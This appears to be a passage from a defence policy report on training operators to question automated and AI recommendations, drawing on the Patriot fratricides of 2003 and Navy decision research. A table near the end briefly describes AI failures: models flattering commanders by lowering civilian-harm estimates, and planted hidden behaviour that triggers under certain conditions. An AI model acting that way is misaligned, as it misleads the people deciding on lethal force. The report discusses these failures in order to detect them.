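During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air defence system made 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two shot down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the assessment that followed, which Hawley worked on as a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory.

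In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, but found that crews had used a largely automatic procedure and had been trained to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the nine missile engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had misidentified even one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

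The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found several other causes. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

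The inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but their training had not focused on the specific threats from Iraq or on recognising false alarms. They had learned to fire early. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley's 2007 report puts the time at less than ten seconds. A crew trained to question the symbol might have saved the Tornado if it had a minute, but if it had less than ten seconds, narrower criteria in the software would have been a better remedy than any training.

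After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. In Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track, and a battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, so its seeker locked on to the F/A-18. (In 2007 Hawley had written that the system misclassified the aircraft itself.)

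The tactical director had either forgotten or never known which mode the batteries were in. His mistake adds a sixth item to the list of things to teach, which is what the system will do next, including in response to an order.

The Army's own inquiry criticised crew training for emphasising "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army didn't teach crews this. Crews could therefore be very good at the drill without knowing how the system typically failed.

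Hawley warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system. None of them can establish how much difference better training would have made, because the identification equipment and the communications also failed.

### What the Army changed

Hawley's team recommended giving soldiers the final say over whether to fire and raising crews' expertise. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control. In a passage that Hawley quotes, it called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

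The Army tried a new coordination centre that would involve more people and information in each decision to fire. It was modelled on the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers. The crew in that centre on one of the cruisers, the Vincennes, misread an airliner's altitude, so a bigger team does not guarantee a better decision.

Crews testing new Patriot software in 2006 completed their training events without reaching the required performance, and mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still frequent during the test. Army evaluators concluded that the software required more operator training than the current standard provided. Poor preparation also made the test hard to interpret, because a mistake could have come from the software or from a crew that hadn't learned to use it.

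By 2017 trainees were practising incidents similar to those of 2003 and learning to query the system's classifications. But Hawley reported that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still left the job before becoming proficient. Crews repeated the old mistakes in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. This suggests that some crews had learned to recognise particular incidents but not to question the system in general.

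The Army Research Institute tried a different kind of practice, a desktop course that Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) describe in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. They built it from events that experts said would require a crew to make a decision. The course used an invented air defence mission in the south-eastern United States and didn't simulate Patriot's classified features. That should make such a course cheaper and easier to share.

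Soldiers who took the course rated their own skills in 11 areas and reported statistically significant improvement in six. But Hawley warns that operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". A stronger test would give trained and untrained crews the same mixture of real and false missile tracks and count how many of each kind they engaged.

### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

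The US Navy had already spent years studying how crews decide under pressure. Its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, or TADMUS, began after the Vincennes shot down the airliner and after an attack on another US ship, the Stark. Johnston and Paris, of the Naval Air Warfare Center, report that three kinds of training improved performance:

- **Stress exposure training** has people practise under conditions such as noise and time pressure, after teaching them what stress does to their thinking.
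- **Team leader training** prepares leaders to run briefings and reviews in which the team corrects its own mistakes.
- **Critical thinking training** teaches officers to look for evidence against their current explanation and to consider others.

Critical thinking training seems the most relevant to AI advice. Before operators have looked at the data, a confidently worded recommendation from software can give them the kind of story that misled the Vincennes crew.

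Researchers varied the workload and the ambiguity of the situation for crews in simulated air warfare, and recorded how each team member responded to events. For example, an aircraft might turn towards the ship at minute 12, and the researchers would record whether anyone reported its altitude.

*Application of Cognitive Load Theory* reports that team training and a decision support system led to better performance with less mental effort. Smith, of the Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Center, says the programme spent its first seven years showing the separate effects of training and software, and its last two studying them together.

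Those results don't show whether crews could tell good advice from bad. Software that is usually right will improve a crew's performance and reduce its workload even if the crew accepts every recommendation. The method could easily be adapted to test this. Evaluators could, for example, insert a wrong recommendation at minute 12 of an exercise and record who questioned it, how soon and on what evidence.

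### Failures, feedback and disagreement

Patriot crews learned about failures too late, so it makes sense to show operators some failures in training, but deciding how many is difficult. If half the recommendations in a course are wrong, operators may learn to expect the same error rate in the field. In an invented example, a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Before training | After training with many failures |
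|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 980 | 20 | 98 |
| Total mistakes | 32 | 100 |

After the training, operators catch ten more errors but also reject 78 more good recommendations. That is well worth it if each rejection only means a two-minute phone call, but it could be disastrous for a ship under missile attack. Trainers can reduce these rejections by giving each failure a realistic cue, so that operators learn to distrust the tool only when the cue appears.

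Operators also need feedback on their own reliance. Telling an analyst that she accepted six of ten wrong labels, five of them in snow, helps her more than telling her that she scored 78 percent, because it shows her what to change. Trainers can give this feedback in exercises because they know the right answers, but it is often unavailable in real operations. If an officer rejects a target and nobody strikes it, for example, she may never find out whether she was right.

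Operators also need to practice disagreeing. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target had no procedure for delaying the strike. A headquarters could create one and rehearse it by giving a junior analyst a good reason to doubt a target an hour before the attack. The trainers would time how long she takes to reach someone with the authority to stop it. In some rehearsals the target should turn out to be valid, so that the trainers can see whether her superior thanks her anyway. Analysts who see colleagues suffer for raising false alarms may keep their own doubts to themselves.

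A meta-analysis of 21 studies (Delise, 2010) found that team training was positively related to team effectiveness. But a team can become faster and more cooperative while its members all trust the same faulty information.

Understanding the software better may not be enough either. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites an urban search and rescue experiment in which structured exercises improved people's understanding of a robot but didn't necessarily improve the team's performance. Trainers should therefore measure how operators use their knowledge as well as how much they know.

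Results from civilian tasks are most useful for deciding what to try in military training. A volunteer sorting hotel reviews and a targeting analyst both need some basis for judging advice besides the advice itself. The size of an effect is less likely to carry over. In the aircraft experiment, West Point cadets were much better at the task than civilians, so they would have had more knowledge to draw on when applying the same lesson about resisting wrong advice. Volunteers also don't face pressure from a superior to have a target ready. The TADMUS crews worked in conditions closer to military ones, but they used 1990s software.

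### Whether operators lose the skill

The last item on the training list, doing the step unaided, may become harder the longer an operator uses the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to AI may erode people's ability to make complex assessments, but they give no data.

Patriot offers some evidence. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". The quoted passage gives no test scores, and automation may not have caused the decline. People who stop practising against aircraft will get worse at keeping track of them whatever equipment they use, and the Army had also cut crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War.

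Maathuis and Cools built a mathematical model of people and AI learning from each other, but it can't help with this question. In their equations, feedback from the AI raises a person's expertise and mental workload lowers it. The equations don't include lack of practice, so an operator with nothing to do never loses skill in the model.

Regular unaided practice is the obvious remedy, and it need not reduce output much. If software lets a crew do five times as much work, switching it off for one shift in ten reduces the crew's total output by 8 percent. Whether practice works probably depends on what people practise. According to Hawley, perhaps the most serious problem with simulators is the difficulty of training for extreme situations, which are the situations in which someone has to step in. A supply officer who plans one easy convoy by hand each month will stay able to plan easy convoys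 but may not be ready to plan a difficult one.

A headquarters could test whether regular practice without the software preserves operators' skills by comparing two groups. One group would switch the software off for one shift in ten, and the other would use it on every shift. Both groups would be tested before they start using the software and again after six months, working without it on 20 ordinary cases and 20 difficult ones each time. If the first group kept its score on the ordinary cases but not on the difficult ones, it would need to practise on harder cases rather than practise more.

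### Training commanders and technical staff

In their 2026 memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to teach commanders and technical staff, as well as operators, how advanced AI can fail. They list failures that researchers have seen in experiments and that could plausibly affect military systems. The last column suggests who could notice each failure.

| Failure | How it might appear | Who could catch it |
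|---|---|---|
| An enemy feeds the system false sensor data | Decoys show up as launchers | An operator with a second, different sensor |
| Developers reward the wrong goal | The target list fills with easy, unimportant targets | A commander who reviews a week of lists |
| The model tells people what they want to hear | Estimates of civilian harm fall when a commander is keen to strike | Someone who asks the same question neutrally |
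| Someone has planted hidden behaviour in the model | It works in tests and fails when a certain condition arises | Technical staff, if anyone |

A model with hidden behaviour acts normally until a trigger appears, so more practice won't protect an operator from it. Technical staff can restrict access to the model and its training data, and look for unusual changes. Commanders need to know that a model can pass a test and still have hidden behaviour.

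In 2025, CSET also recommended official qualifications, with exams, for operators involved in lethal operations. It recommended that units renew their certification regularly, share performance figures with data scientists and appoint an officer to record mistakes and failures.

More than 100,000 people use Maven, so limiting exams to lethal operations keeps the number of people tested manageable. But it could leave out people whose work matters just as much. For example, the analyst who noticed changes at the Minab school years before the strike was not choosing a target. Anyone who updates targeting records should probably have to qualify too.

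### Exams and software updates

An exam needs enough cases of wrong advice to distinguish good operators from lucky ones. Suppose two operators receive wrong advice after giving a correct first answer. One keeps her answer 80 percent of the time, and the other does so half the time. The table shows their chances of passing two possible exams.

| | 5 such cases, pass mark 4 | 20 such cases, pass mark 14 |
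|---|---|---|
| Operator who resists 80 percent of the time | 74 percent | 91 percent |
| Operator who resists 50 percent of the time | 19 percent | 6 percent |

The longer exam is better for both the operator and the headquarters. It should include many correct recommendations, or a candidate could pass by rejecting everything. With 60 correct recommendations added, the exam would take 96 minutes at 72 seconds per case.

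An operator's qualification can go out of date when the software changes, even if the change is an improvement. Suppose an update to the snow-blind classifier raises its score on snowy images from 8 out of 20 to 18 and leaves its score on clear images at 72 out of 80. An operator who accepts its labels on clear images but still uses her own judgement in snow will get 86 of the 100 images right. She would get 90 right by accepting every label.

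When a system is updated, a unit could ask the developers to run the old and new versions on the same cases and list where the answers differ. If the differences are few and scattered, a short notice may be enough. If they change a cue that operators rely on, as in the snow example, operators should practise with the new version and retake part of the exam. The 2006 Patriot test is a reason not to count attendance as proof of retraining, because those crews had attended the training too.

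### Whether growing trust is a good sign

Officials said that operators' trust in the software steadily increased during DASH 3, according to DVIDS. Trust ought to grow if people start out sceptical of a good tool, but it will also grow if they don't see the tool fail. If 97 percent of a tool's plans are valid, an operator who sees 30 of them has about a 40 percent chance of seeing no invalid ones.

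Patriot's history is a reason to be careful about trust based on past success. Hawley says the Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War very pleased with the system, which led to complacency and too much reliance on automatic mode. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident.

A better test would record how often crews accept right and wrong recommendations at the start and end of an exercise. In this invented example, two crews begin with the same scores.

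| | Both crews, first day | Crew A, last day | Crew B, last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the software, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 70 percent | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 percent | 15 percent | 85 percent |

Suppose two crews finish training with more trust in the software, and both accept more of its good advice. Crew A has also learned to recognise bad advice, but Crew B now accepts nearly all advice. Both crews would get the same score on a survey of trust.

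The organisers could also give some crews a weakened version of the software, without telling any crew which version it has. Well-trained crews should come to rely on the weakened version less, at least in the situations where it fails. The last day's scenarios should be new to everyone, and the failures should have cues that a careful operator could find. Afterwards, the organisers should tell each crew which version it used, so that nobody takes the wrong lesson back to their unit.
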